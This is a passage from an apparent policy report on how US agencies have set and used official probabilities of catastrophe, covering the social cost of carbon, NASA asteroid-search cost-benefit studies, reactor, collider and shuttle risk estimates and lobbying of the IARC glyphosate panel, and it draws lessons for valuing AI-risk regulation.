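EPA followed much of the National Academies' advice. It replaced the climate parts of the three old models with a single climate model, FaIR, and averaged three newer estimates of damage. It also used probabilities for future population, income and emissions, which the group had left unweighted in 2010. The research institute Resources for the Future had developed these probabilities partly from surveys of experts, and they are still expert judgments.

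Most of the difference between $21 and $190 comes from several changes made at once, so the estimates are easier to compare for the same year and a similar discount rate. At a starting rate of 2.5%, EPA's estimate for emissions in 2020 is $120, a little over twice the 2010 group's value after adjusting for inflation. Lowering the starting rate to 2% raises EPA's estimate by more than half.

EPA also said that its estimates were probably too low. They omit most damage from extreme weather and tipping points, which in effect counts that damage as zero. After more than a decade of work on the figure, EPA still had no satisfactory way to include some of the climate outcomes that most resemble a catastrophe.

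On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump disbanded the group again and withdrew its estimates. In May 2025 OIRA told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute required it. Agencies could still describe the effects in words, but most no longer had a dollar figure for climate benefits to compare with a rule's cost.

The administration has since repealed many of the rules themselves. In February 2026, EPA repealed the endangerment finding, its 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. EPA estimates that ending the vehicle limits will save Americans money, but Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates a net cost to Americans of more than $700 billion over about 25 years.

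EPA has also repealed part of its carbon standards for power plants, according to GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). In late October the administration announced that it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production (Zycher, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*, 2026). EPA had apparently prepared its 2023 estimates for the methane rule.

As of late 2026, federal agencies have no common social cost of carbon. The idea survives in some states. Virginia's governor refers to it in a new energy plan, as Pope (2026) reported in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*

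### What carries over to AI

An agency would have a similar problem interpreting an official range for AI risk. Suppose a panel says the chance that AI kills all 330 million Americans within ten years is "likely" between 0.1% and 1%, with a best estimate of 0.3%. The agency needs an average to calculate the expected loss. It might give a weight of two-thirds to 0.3%, one-sixth to 0.05%, and one-sixth to values above 1%.

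The overall average is about 0.5% if that last sixth averages 2%, and about 5.2% if it averages 30%. Both are consistent with the panel's wording. The five-year delay in the earlier example is worth its cost only above a probability of about 4.8%, so the average the agency assumes for that sixth could decide whether the delay passes the cost-benefit test. The $10 billion testing rule would pass with either average if it removed a tenth of the risk.

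The agency would also have to choose whose deaths to count. Counting everyone in the world instead of only Americans would multiply the loss from human extinction by about 25. A new administration could reverse that choice without disputing the panel's probability, just as the Trump administration switched from counting global climate damage to counting only domestic damage in 2017. The discount rate would probably matter less than it has for climate if the feared catastrophe is within a decade.

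The comparison with climate sensitivity is weaker in other respects. Climate sensitivity is a physical quantity that stays the same whatever rules a government adopts. Scientists can estimate it from several kinds of evidence, each with different weaknesses, and check whether the results agree. The evidence on AI catastrophe consists of expert surveys, tests of AI systems and arguments about how such systems might behave, with no past catastrophes to check them against.

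The chance of an AI catastrophe also depends on what people do, including whether the government adopts the rule under analysis. Suppose a panel thinks the chance is 3% without a testing rule and 1% with it, and that the government is equally likely to adopt the rule or not. If the panel publishes only the average, 2%, an agency may use it as the baseline probability, even though it already includes part of the rule's effect. If the agency correctly believes that the rule removes two-thirds of the risk, it will then calculate a reduction of 1.3 percentage points instead of 2.

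Publishing the figure could also change the risk. Developers might respond to a high estimate by taking more care, or governments by preparing other rules, which would make the estimate out of date by the time an agency uses it.

AI risk also has no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a tonne from a power plant in Ohio causes about as much warming as a tonne from a car in California. Once officials had a value per tonne, any agency could apply it to its own rules. But two AI rules that cost the same, or cover the same number of systems, may reduce the risk by very different amounts.

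The interagency group intended its values only for rules with a small effect on total global emissions, and left open whether they would suit larger changes. An AI safety rule, by contrast, might be meant to prevent most of the risk.

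## Using impact probabilities to justify spending on asteroid defence

NASA used an official estimate of the chance of an asteroid catastrophe directly in a cost-benefit analysis, which compared the cost of searching for asteroids with the expected deaths that a search would prevent. NASA was not required to do this analysis, because OIRA reviews regulations and a telescope is a purchase. Two years later Congress wrote the result into law, but it was slow to fund the search.

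### The 2003 study

By 2002 NASA was well on its way to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than 1 kilometer across. It asked a team of astronomers and military specialists whether to look for smaller ones too. The team reported in NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003).

The team sorted asteroids into size classes. For each class, it multiplied the number of asteroids that pass close to the Earth's orbit by the chance that any one of them hits in a given year and by the average number of deaths per impact. It estimated deaths from blasts on land, tsunamis and, for the largest asteroids, worldwide damage to the climate. No one has observed an impact that damaged the climate worldwide, so the team assumed that the smallest asteroids able to do this would kill 10% of humanity, the next class 20%, and so on.

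For asteroids between 1.42 and 1.79 kilometers across, the calculation runs as follows:

1. There are about 36 of them, and each has an 8.4 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth in a given year. Together they produce one impact every 3.3 million years.
2. An impact kills 10% of a world population of 6 billion, or 600 million people.
3. The expected loss is therefore about 184 deaths a year.
4. The team predicted that by 2008 existing telescopes would have found three quarters of these asteroids. The nine still unknown would account for about 45 expected deaths a year.

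Finding an asteroid changes the assessed risk without changing the asteroid's path. Each unknown asteroid in this class contributes about five expected deaths a year, because nobody knows whether it will hit. Once astronomers show that it will miss the Earth for the next century, those five deaths are removed from the total. If they find instead that it will hit, the assessed risk jumps, but governments would probably have decades to deflect it. Nearly all the lives saved by a search are saved in this second, very rare case, so the calculation assumes that deflection works. It omits the cost of deflection. NASA first tested the idea in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft called DART into a small asteroid and altered its orbit around a larger one.

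The team estimated that the asteroids of all sizes still undiscovered in 2008 would cause about 300 casualties a year, with a range from 81 to 1,105. More than half of the 300 were people in the path of tsunamis, and the team thought perhaps only a tenth of those would die. Since an asteroid can hit any country, the team counted deaths worldwide. It valued each at $1.6 million, a US figure scaled down to average world income.

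The team then compared 29 search systems, including the existing LINEAR telescope in New Mexico. The table shows four of them.

| System | Cost, with ten years of operation | Benefit per dollar after 10 years | Benefit per dollar after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing LINEAR telescope | $12.5 million | $181 | $260 |
| New 1-meter telescope in Hawaii | $34.7 million | $119 | $210 |
| 1-meter telescope in low Earth orbit | $223 million | $21 | $40 |
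| 1-meter space telescope near Venus's orbit | $328 million | $13 | $28 |

Every system would pay for itself within a year on the team's central estimate of the risk. The cheapest had the highest return per dollar, but the more expensive ones would find more asteroids. The telescope near Venus's orbit would cost $293 million more than the one in Hawaii, but over 20 years it would yield about $9.0 billion in benefits rather than $7.3 billion, a difference of $1.7 billion.

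The team proposed to eliminate 90% of the risk from asteroids smaller than a kilometer, a goal it did not choose by comparing these returns. It calculated that this meant finding 90% of the hazardous asteroids 140 meters or larger. Systems that could do so within 20 years cost between $236 million and $397 million.

The 140-meter threshold didn't depend much on the exact level of risk, because the team's low, central and high estimates divided the risk among asteroid sizes in almost the same way. The case for searching didn't depend much on it either. At $1.6 million per life, the $397 million system has to prevent about 250 deaths to break even, or 12 a year for 20 years. The low estimate is about 36 deaths a year if nine out of ten people in the tsunami zones survive, so a lower bound on the risk would have been enough to justify the search.

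### What the 2017 update changed

NASA later asked a new team, again chaired by Grant Stokes, to repeat the analysis. *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (Stokes, Barbee and colleagues, 2017) kept the 140-meter goal but changed many of the numbers it was based on.

| | 2003 study | 2017 study |
|---|---|---|
| Impacts by asteroids larger than 1 km | One in about 500,000 years | One in about 500,000 years |
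| Casualties a year from blasts on land, all asteroids | 61 | 47 |
| Casualties a year from tsunamis, all asteroids | 182 | 3 |
| Casualties a year from global effects, all asteroids | 1,011 | 2,435 |
| Casualties a year from asteroids not yet found when the new search begins | About 300 | About 180 |
| Cost of meeting the 140-meter goal | $236–397 million | $750 million–$2 billion |
| Time needed | 7–20 years | 9–25 years |

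The estimated frequency of large impacts barely changed in 14 years, but the estimated harm changed a great deal. The tsunami figure fell by a factor of about 60, partly because newer models showed that an asteroid exploding above the sea seldom causes a dangerous wave, and partly because the 2003 figure included everyone in the flooded area. The figure for global effects more than doubled. An analyst can know the probability of a catastrophe fairly well and still badly misestimate the expected loss.

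Costs rose partly because NASA had become more cautious in estimating them. Stokes and colleagues also concluded that meeting the goal would require at least one space telescope. A half-meter infrared telescope stationed between the Earth and the Sun would cost $766 million, including ten years of operation. In its first five years it would yield $2.5 billion in benefits, compared with $0.3 billion from continuing with existing telescopes.

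Most of that benefit comes from finding the few remaining asteroids large enough to cause global damage, which account for 95% of the remaining risk. Without them, the telescope's benefit over ten years is only $578 million, less than it costs. The case for the telescope therefore depends heavily on how many people a very large impact would kill, which nobody has observed. In the 2017 simulations, a 1-kilometer asteroid killed 111 million people on average, but half of those impacts had no global effects.

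### From analysis to law to budget

An earlier NASA report, from 1992, had recommended a search that would cost about $50 million for equipment and $10 million to $15 million a year to run. The project did not go ahead in that form. According to *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, a history of the program, a significant push came in July 1994, when astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter.

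In March 1998, an astronomer announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, and others ruled it out within a day or so. The film *Deep Impact*, about a comet on course for the Earth, opened in May. That same month NASA told a congressional subcommittee that it would find 90% of the asteroids larger than a kilometer within ten years. It reached this goal in 2011, about three years late.

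The 2003 study more clearly influenced the next goal. In 2005 Congress directed NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects of 140 meters or more by the end of 2020. This goal went further than the study's recommendation because it included all near-Earth objects, not just the roughly one-fifth that come close enough to the Earth's orbit to be hazardous.

Congress did not add money to match the goal. NASA was spending about $4 million a year on the search, and at that rate the cheapest system that met the goal would have taken almost 60 years to pay for. In a 2009 interim report, the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, called the spending relatively small. A decade later, an expert committee found that Congress had "failed to provide specific funding" for the task, as SpaceNews reported.

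Spending rose to about $40 million in 2014 and about $150 million in 2019, though much of the 2019 money was for the DART spacecraft. The first increases followed President Obama's 2010 plan to send astronauts to an asteroid. Another came after an asteroid about 20 meters across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 and injured more than a thousand people. In neither case had a new official estimate of the risk come out beforehand.

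The space telescope took even longer. Its designers first proposed it in the mid-2000s, under the name NEOCam, in a NASA competition for planetary science missions. NASA judged the proposals on scientific merit and gave little weight to the expected deaths the telescope would prevent. It reached the final round of a later competition but lost in 2017. NASA (2018) then compared the cost and performance of search systems again, and in 2019 the agency stopped requiring the telescope, now called NEO Surveyor, to compete for selection.

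In 2022 NASA proposed cutting the telescope's funding for the following year to make room for other planetary missions, and postponed the launch from 2026 to 2028. Based on Stokes and colleagues' figures, the first two years of work by such a telescope are worth about $700 million more than continuing with existing telescopes. In December 2022 NASA committed to a launch by June 2028 at a total cost of $1.2 billion. Congress's deadline had already passed, and more than half of the asteroids had still not been found.

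The official probability seems to have influenced what NASA looked for and which telescope it chose, but not how much it spent or when. The timing of the scares and the films doesn't prove that they drove the spending, since members of Congress may have had several reasons to act. But if the calculation had been decisive, a search that paid for itself within a year would probably not have gone two decades without its main telescope. An expert committee described asteroid surveys as a form of insurance and left policymakers to decide how much to spend on them, according to ScienceBlog's *Report examines options for detecting and countering near-Earth objects*.

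Chevalier objects to Jones's spending model by using US spending on asteroid defense to gauge how much people value preventing extinction. This history weakens that objection. If competitions between science missions and a meteor that happened to explode over Russia determined much of that spending, it reveals little about what people would pay to prevent extinction.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The NASA studies estimate how often asteroids of a given size hit the Earth. Astronomers also calculate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit on a particular date, and one of these figures made headlines worldwide in early 2025.

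A telescope in Chile first detected the asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 meters across, in late December 2024. By the end of January, NASA had put the chance that it would hit the Earth on December 22, 2032, above 1%, high enough for an international network of observatories to issue a formal warning. The estimate reached 3.1% on February 18, the highest NASA had recorded for an asteroid of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day and to 0.004% by February 24.

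NASA and the European Space Agency explained that such a rise and fall is normal. Early observations leave a wide band where the asteroid might be on the possible impact date. Suppose the band is 1 million kilometers long, every position in it is equally likely, and the Earth, about 13,000 kilometers across, lies inside it. The chance of an impact is then 1.3%. If new observations shorten the band to 400,000 kilometers and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3.3%. Once the band no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops almost to zero.

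The collapse does not show that the 3.1% estimate was a mistake. If the estimates are sound, about 31 out of 32 asteroids given a 3.1% chance of impact will miss.

The percentage also didn't measure how much harm the asteroid would do. In Stokes and colleagues' simulations, a 60-meter asteroid causes about 560 casualties on average, since most of the Earth's surface is sea or thinly populated land. At a 3.1% chance of impact, that gives about 17 expected casualties. The true figure could have been much higher, because the asteroid's possible path crossed densely populated parts of Africa and South Asia. With almost eight years until the possible impact, governments had time to wait a few weeks for better observations before paying for anything else.

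After ruling out an impact with Earth, astronomers calculated the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon. NASA's estimate rose to 4.3% in June 2025. A lunar impact would not have endangered people on the ground, although debris might have damaged satellites. In early 2026, observations from the James Webb Space Telescope ruled out a lunar impact as well.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

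No large asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, but astronomers can estimate how often impacts happen from other evidence, such as craters on the Moon. They can also check how complete their catalog of asteroids is. If a telescope spots 100 asteroids of a given size and 90 are already in the catalog, astronomers have probably found about 90% of the asteroids that size. For smaller asteroids, the 2003 team's estimate of how many exist was within a factor of about two of other groups' estimates. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 can't be checked against a catalog. The median forecasts of AI experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of eight, and individual estimates differ by far more.

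Asteroids also do not respond to the people searching for them, so NASA's teams could simulate how many each telescope would find and convert the result directly into a risk reduction. An AI agency cannot do the same for the hypothetical $10 billion testing rule, because the rule's effect depends on how developers respond. Once astronomers have ruled out an impact by a particular asteroid, that finding holds for about a century, whereas a safe result for one AI system is weak evidence about its successor a few months later.

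A few nights of observation reduced the estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth from 3% to almost zero. When research can settle a question with so little effort, the value of information is high and an agency has good reason to wait. But an official estimate of a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe might stay near 3% for years. Tests and incidents could raise or lower it, but no known measurement would bring it close to zero or to certainty. The agency would have to decide on its rule while the estimate was still in dispute.

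NASA and the European Space Agency also estimated the probability of the same event, a collision on a stated day, and their separate calculations peaked at 3.1% and 2.8%. But public estimates of AI risk often refer to different events. An AI agency could reduce this confusion by asking experts for a separate probability for each range of deaths, such as 10,000 to 1 million or more than 100 million, much as the 2003 team divided asteroids into size classes.

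## How official catastrophe figures have been misread and misused

Most people who use an official probability see it in a summary or a press release, without the calculation behind it. US officials and scientists have published probabilities for a reactor meltdown, the destruction of the Earth by a physics experiment, and the loss of a space shuttle. In each case they presented the risk as smaller or better known than their evidence justified.

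### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of reactor accidents. It wanted a basis for advising Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability, and some of its officials hoped to prove that reactors were safe. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, directed the study, which took about 60 people three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator in 1975, published the results that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

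No US commercial reactor of the type studied had melted down, so Rasmussen's team divided a meltdown into steps for which it had some data. It used event trees, which start with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and follow the ways it could develop as safety systems work or fail. It also used fault trees, which start with the failure of one system and trace it back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, the chance of a meltdown by this route is 1 in 100,000 a year. The team added up all the routes and estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

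Multiplying the chances in this way is correct only if the failures are independent. If two pumps each fail one time in 100, multiplying gives a double failure one time in 10,000. But if a fire also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, a double failure is about eleven times as likely as that. Seven months before the study came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems at once, and the operators had to improvise a way to cool the reactor.

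In the executive summary, the NRC estimated that 100 reactors had a 1 in a million chance per year of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people, the same as the chance that a meteor would hit a US population center and kill 1,000. A footnote explained that the reactor figures covered only deaths soon after the accident. Elsewhere, the summary gave each reactor a 1 in a million chance per year of an accident that would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. That could add up to several thousand cancers, and for 100 reactors the chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000 per year. If most of those cancers were fatal, a reactor accident that killed at least 1,000 people was about 100 times as likely as the meteor strike.

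In notes under its graphs, the NRC gave the uncertainty as a factor of five either way for the probability and a factor of four for the number of deaths. Its press release described the study as "objective and meaningful" and gave people living near a reactor a one-in-five-billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. Opponents have also misstated the study's comparison with meteorites. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, describes it as a claim that a person is more likely to be hit by a meteorite than harmed by a reactor accident, but the NRC was comparing meteorite strikes and reactor accidents that each kill 1,000 people.

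### The Lewis review and what survived it

After Representative Morris Udall complained about the summary, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty, because of scarce data, poor statistics and an inadequate treatment of failures with a shared cause. Other weaknesses made the risk look too high. For example, the team had often chosen cautious values and had given operators no credit for improvising. Lewis repeated on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he had no reason to think the study had understated the risk itself.

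By 1978 the largest US commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the usual statistical rule, that record supports 95% confidence only that the chance of a meltdown is below about 1 in 100 per reactor per year. The study's figure was 200 times lower, and the difference came entirely from calculation. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that the method could give high confidence in a figure so far below the limit supported by operating experience.

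Understating the uncertainty can distort a cost-benefit analysis even if the central figure is right. Suppose the median estimate of a catastrophe's probability is 1 in 20,000 and the uncertainty follows a log-normal curve, which has a long upper tail. If the analysis assumes a 90% chance that the probability is within a factor of five of the median, the average is about 1 in 12,000. If that range should be a factor of 30, the average is about 1 in 2,400, so the expected loss is about five times as large with the same median.

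*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* disputes the group's view of the numbers. It compares the group's findings with those of EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, and argues that the study's results were most likely too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and declared the study's estimate of the overall risk unreliable, its chairman told Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It told its staff to include the Lewis report with every future copy of the study. Staff could no longer base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities, but they could use them to compare one design with another. Such comparisons are often more reliable than the absolute figures, because an error that affects both designs equally cancels out.

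Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant and operator errors. Rasmussen's team had identified both as important sources of risk. If the probability of a meltdown were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the probability of one in the first 300 reactor-years would be about 1.5%. One accident is weak evidence against that estimate, but it made higher estimates easier to believe.

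The accident revived the method. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, writes in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* that by 1982 its chairman considered the method important for licensing and setting research priorities. The NRC adopted a formal policy on using it in 1995, according to its Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006). Today the agency combines calculated probabilities with engineers' judgment. Wellock thinks the method became more useful once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest technology.

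### The collider and the end of the world

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might convert the matter around it, and eventually the whole Earth, into more of the same. The physicist Frank Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but questions in the media multiplied, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts. The laboratory's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the danger.

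The four, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, thought that theory alone ruled out a disaster, because several well-supported arguments would all have to be wrong. They also calculated an upper bound on the risk from the survival of the Moon, where cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for about 5 billion years. One version runs as follows:

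1. RHIC will produce about 200 billion gold collisions in ten years.
2. Suppose the chance of a dangerous strangelet in each collision is just high enough for RHIC to make one, on average, in that time.
3. At that rate, about 10,000 of them would have formed and survived on the Moon.
4. The Moon still exists, so the true rate must be roughly 10,000 times lower or less. The chance of a disaster at RHIC is therefore below about 1 in 10,000.

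Other assumptions gave bounds of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5 billion. Busza and colleagues took the lowest bound most seriously, but wrote that the other two cases still left "a comfortable margin of error".

On the most pessimistic assumptions, the Moon's survival gives no useful bound. Three physicists at CERN, the European physics laboratory, used exploding stars instead in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999). If collisions between cosmic rays in space often made dangerous strangelets, some would end up in stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more explosions than they do. The resulting bound was equivalent to a risk of at most 1 in 50 million over ten years of operation. The physicists called it "safe and stringent" and concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as the bound allows,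 RHIC would make an average of one dangerous strangelet in that time, and the chance of destroying the Earth would be about 63%.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that these bounds were far too weak for the stakes. He multiplied one of them, 1 in 50 million, by a world population of 6 billion to get 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that RHIC would not have won political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He calculated that the chance of killing everyone would have to be below about 1 in a million billion per year to be consistent with British limits on risks from nuclear waste, even if future generations were given no value. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

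The multiplication is correct as long as readers treat the result as a ceiling. Kent stressed that the bounds do not estimate the actual risk, which is zero if current theory is right. He conceded that the benefits of new physics might justify some risk, but noted that nobody had made that case for RHIC. Some people at the two laboratories discussed a different test, which an experiment passes if it is less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction. The asteroid risk is about 1 in a billion per year. Kent replied that an existing danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. The bound from exploding stars, 1 in 500 million per year, would narrowly fail that test anyway.

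After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions of their bounds and wrote that they were not trying to decide what limit would be acceptable. They also acknowledged that the bounds might not hold if strangelets had certain unlucky properties, as Kent (2000) noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. As Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original version. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

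### The shuttle odds

NASA flew the space shuttle often enough for its risk estimates to be checked, although the loss of a shuttle is not a catastrophe in the sense used here. Before Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100. In an appendix to the commission's report, he pointed out that at the managers' odds NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

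The managers had no better data than the engineers. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials answered that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", which treated the safety they needed as if they had measured it.

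Challenger was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing a shuttle by then would have been 1 in 4,000. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 22%. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or 1 in 68. In 2011 its analysts estimated that the early flights had faced a risk of about 1 in 10, so even the engineers had probably been too optimistic.

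### Common misuses and their effects

| Misuse | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taking an upper bound as the best estimate | Treating Kent's 120 deaths as a forecast | Overstates the risk |
| Reducing a range to its midpoint | Quoting 1 in 20,000 for a meltdown without the range | Understates the average risk if the midpoint is the median and the upper tail is long |
| Quoting a conditional figure without its condition | Quoting a reactor's risk without the assumption that its operator follows every rule | Understates the risk if the condition is favorable, overstates it if not |
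| Using the baseline probability as the risk reduction | Crediting an AI testing rule with removing the whole risk | Overstates the rule's benefit |
| Keeping an old figure after the facts change | Directing readers to the first collider report after its authors had revised it | Either |
| Counting only part of the harm | Comparing reactors with meteors by early deaths alone | Understates the loss |
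| Stating a goal as a measurement | Giving 1 in 100,000 for the shuttle | Understates the risk |

The conditions attached to a risk figure are especially easy to overlook. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, points out that reactor risk figures assume plants that meet every regulation, have no design faults and do not age, so ignoring those conditions understates the risk. For AI, ignoring the condition often overstates it. If an expert gives a 10% chance of extinction assuming that someone builds superintelligent AI, and a 50% chance that anyone does, the overall chance of extinction by that route is 5%.

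A figure can also become out of date because people use it to reduce the risk. Rasmussen's team traced much of the meltdown risk in one type of reactor to a valve problem. The affected plants had dealt with it by 1978, so the published probability was then too high for them. The NRC had warned in the summary against multiplying its figures by the 1,000 reactors it imagined for the year 2000, because later designs would differ.

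Two of these mistakes together could reverse the result of the cost-benefit analysis for the hypothetical $10 billion testing rule. Suppose a panel's best estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe with one million deaths is 0.1%, with an upper bound of 1%, and suppose the rule removes a tenth of the risk. Using the best estimate, the benefit is $1 billion, so the rule fails. If the agency uses the upper bound instead, the benefit is $10 billion and the rule breaks even. If it also assumes the rule removes the entire 1% risk, the benefit is $100 billion.

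An agency may use an upper bound without realizing it, because many safety assessors deliberately make cautious assumptions. If an assessor doubles the estimate at each of five steps, the result is 32 times the best estimate. That may be sensible when setting a safety limit, but a cost-benefit analysis needs the average outcome. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, raised this problem during OMB's 2023 revision of Circular A-4. In *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, Dudley (2025) suggested that OMB give agencies more guidance on risk-assessment inputs that are incompatible with cost-benefit analysis.

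### What happens without an official figure

These mistakes support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that governments should not base policy on unreliable probabilities of extinction from AI. But when officials give no probability, other people supply their own. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people, but it gave no firm probability because it did not think anyone could calculate one. Its study became a favorite of nuclear power's critics, according to the American Nuclear Society, and readers were free to imagine that such an accident was likely.

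In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos examined whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They explained why it almost certainly could not, but gave no probability. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had told her the calculated chance of catastrophe was slightly less than three in a million. Kent found nothing in the physicists' analysis that could have produced this figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made it up and that it was far too high.

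When a risk has no official estimate, analyses often count it as zero, as EPA's social cost of carbon does with most of the damage from tipping points. NASA's guide to risk assessment repeats a story, which it calls a legend, that an early calculation gave the Moon landings such a poor chance of success that the agency stopped calculating such risks until after Challenger. If the story is true, NASA's reluctance to publish a discouraging number made it easier for managers to claim that the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000.

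Discrediting a figure can also lead people to neglect the useful work behind it. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the NRC had paid too little attention to small leaks and human error, although Rasmussen's team had shown their importance. An NRC official recalled that the agency's later decision to distance itself from Rasmussen's study had a "chilling effect" on its staff. Lewis's group had recommended a less drastic approach, in which analysts with inadequate data would still map how accidents could happen, give bounds where they could, and state the limits of their knowledge without pressure to quantify the rest.

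## Political pressure on panels whose findings trigger regulation

When a scientific panel's estimate determines whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test, everyone who would gain or lose from the rule has a reason to influence the panel. They can try to change who sits on it, how it words its findings, when it reports or who funds it. Cancer researchers and climate scientists have faced such pressure for years, and some evidence suggests that scientists play down alarming results even without outside pressure.

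### When influencing a panel pays

Suppose the hypothetical $10 billion testing rule would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that kills one million people. It passes a cost-benefit test only if the panel puts the baseline probability at 1% or more. A developer that would bear a third of the cost saves about $3.3 billion if the panel says 0.9% instead of 1.1%, so it could rationally spend up to $33 million to make the lower figure one percentage point more likely. The rule's benefit is worth only about $30 to each US resident, so few people would pay to defend the higher figure.

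Replacing one panel member can change whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test. Suppose five experts put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%, and the rule breaks even at the median of 1%. If an expert who says 0.1% replaces the one who says 10%, the median falls to 0.5% and the rule's costs exceed its expected benefits.

Pressure on a panel matters much less when a rule's benefits are far above or below its costs. If the catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, the same rule passes at any baseline probability above about 0.003%, so its opponents would gain nothing by persuading a panel to lower its estimate from 1% to 0.5%.

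### The cancer agency and the weedkiller

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The German company Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018.

IARC (2018) explains that its classification grades the strength of the evidence that a substance causes cancer, not the number of cancers it causes, which is why plutonium and processed meat are in the same top group. The classification therefore doesn't give the probability that a user will get cancer. EPA and the European Union's food safety authority disagreed with IARC about glyphosate. The European authority attributed the difference partly to IARC's aim of screening for possible dangers, according to FoodNavigator's *EFSA defends its stance on glyphosate as the war of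 words continues* (2016).

IARC cannot regulate, but its finding led California to label glyphosate as a carcinogen and cancer patients to sue Monsanto. By 2019 the company faced as many as 11,000 cases, according to The Intercept's *Emails Show Monsanto Orchestrated GOP Effort to Intimidate Cancer Researchers* (2019). The first jury to reach a verdict awarded a former groundskeeper $289 million, which a judge reduced to $78 million.

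Those lawsuits forced Monsanto to hand over internal documents. *Spinning Science & Silencing Scientists* (2018), a partisan report by the Democratic minority staff of the House Science Committee, summarizes them and quotes the emails at length. A month before IARC's decision, Monsanto had a plan for responding to an unfavorable one, including an effort to generate outrage. Its employees drafted an article criticizing IARC that *Forbes* published under another writer's name and later removed. One of its toxicologists recorded that he "ghost wrote" a 2015 review of the cancer evidence. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026), a journal retracted a review from 2000 in December 2025, eight years after emails showed that Monsanto employees had ghostwritten it. The publisher is investigating two more papers,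 whose authors deny any ghostwriting.

Monsanto also targeted IARC's funding. Its consultants drafted a letter for a Republican congressman to send to the National Institutes of Health, IARC's largest funder. The draft included a threat to reassess the institutes' budget. The Intercept could not establish what his office did with the draft, but he soon sent a letter with similar demands in different words. Other Republicans opened inquiries, and a House committee cut $2 million from US support for IARC, whose budget was about $40 million.

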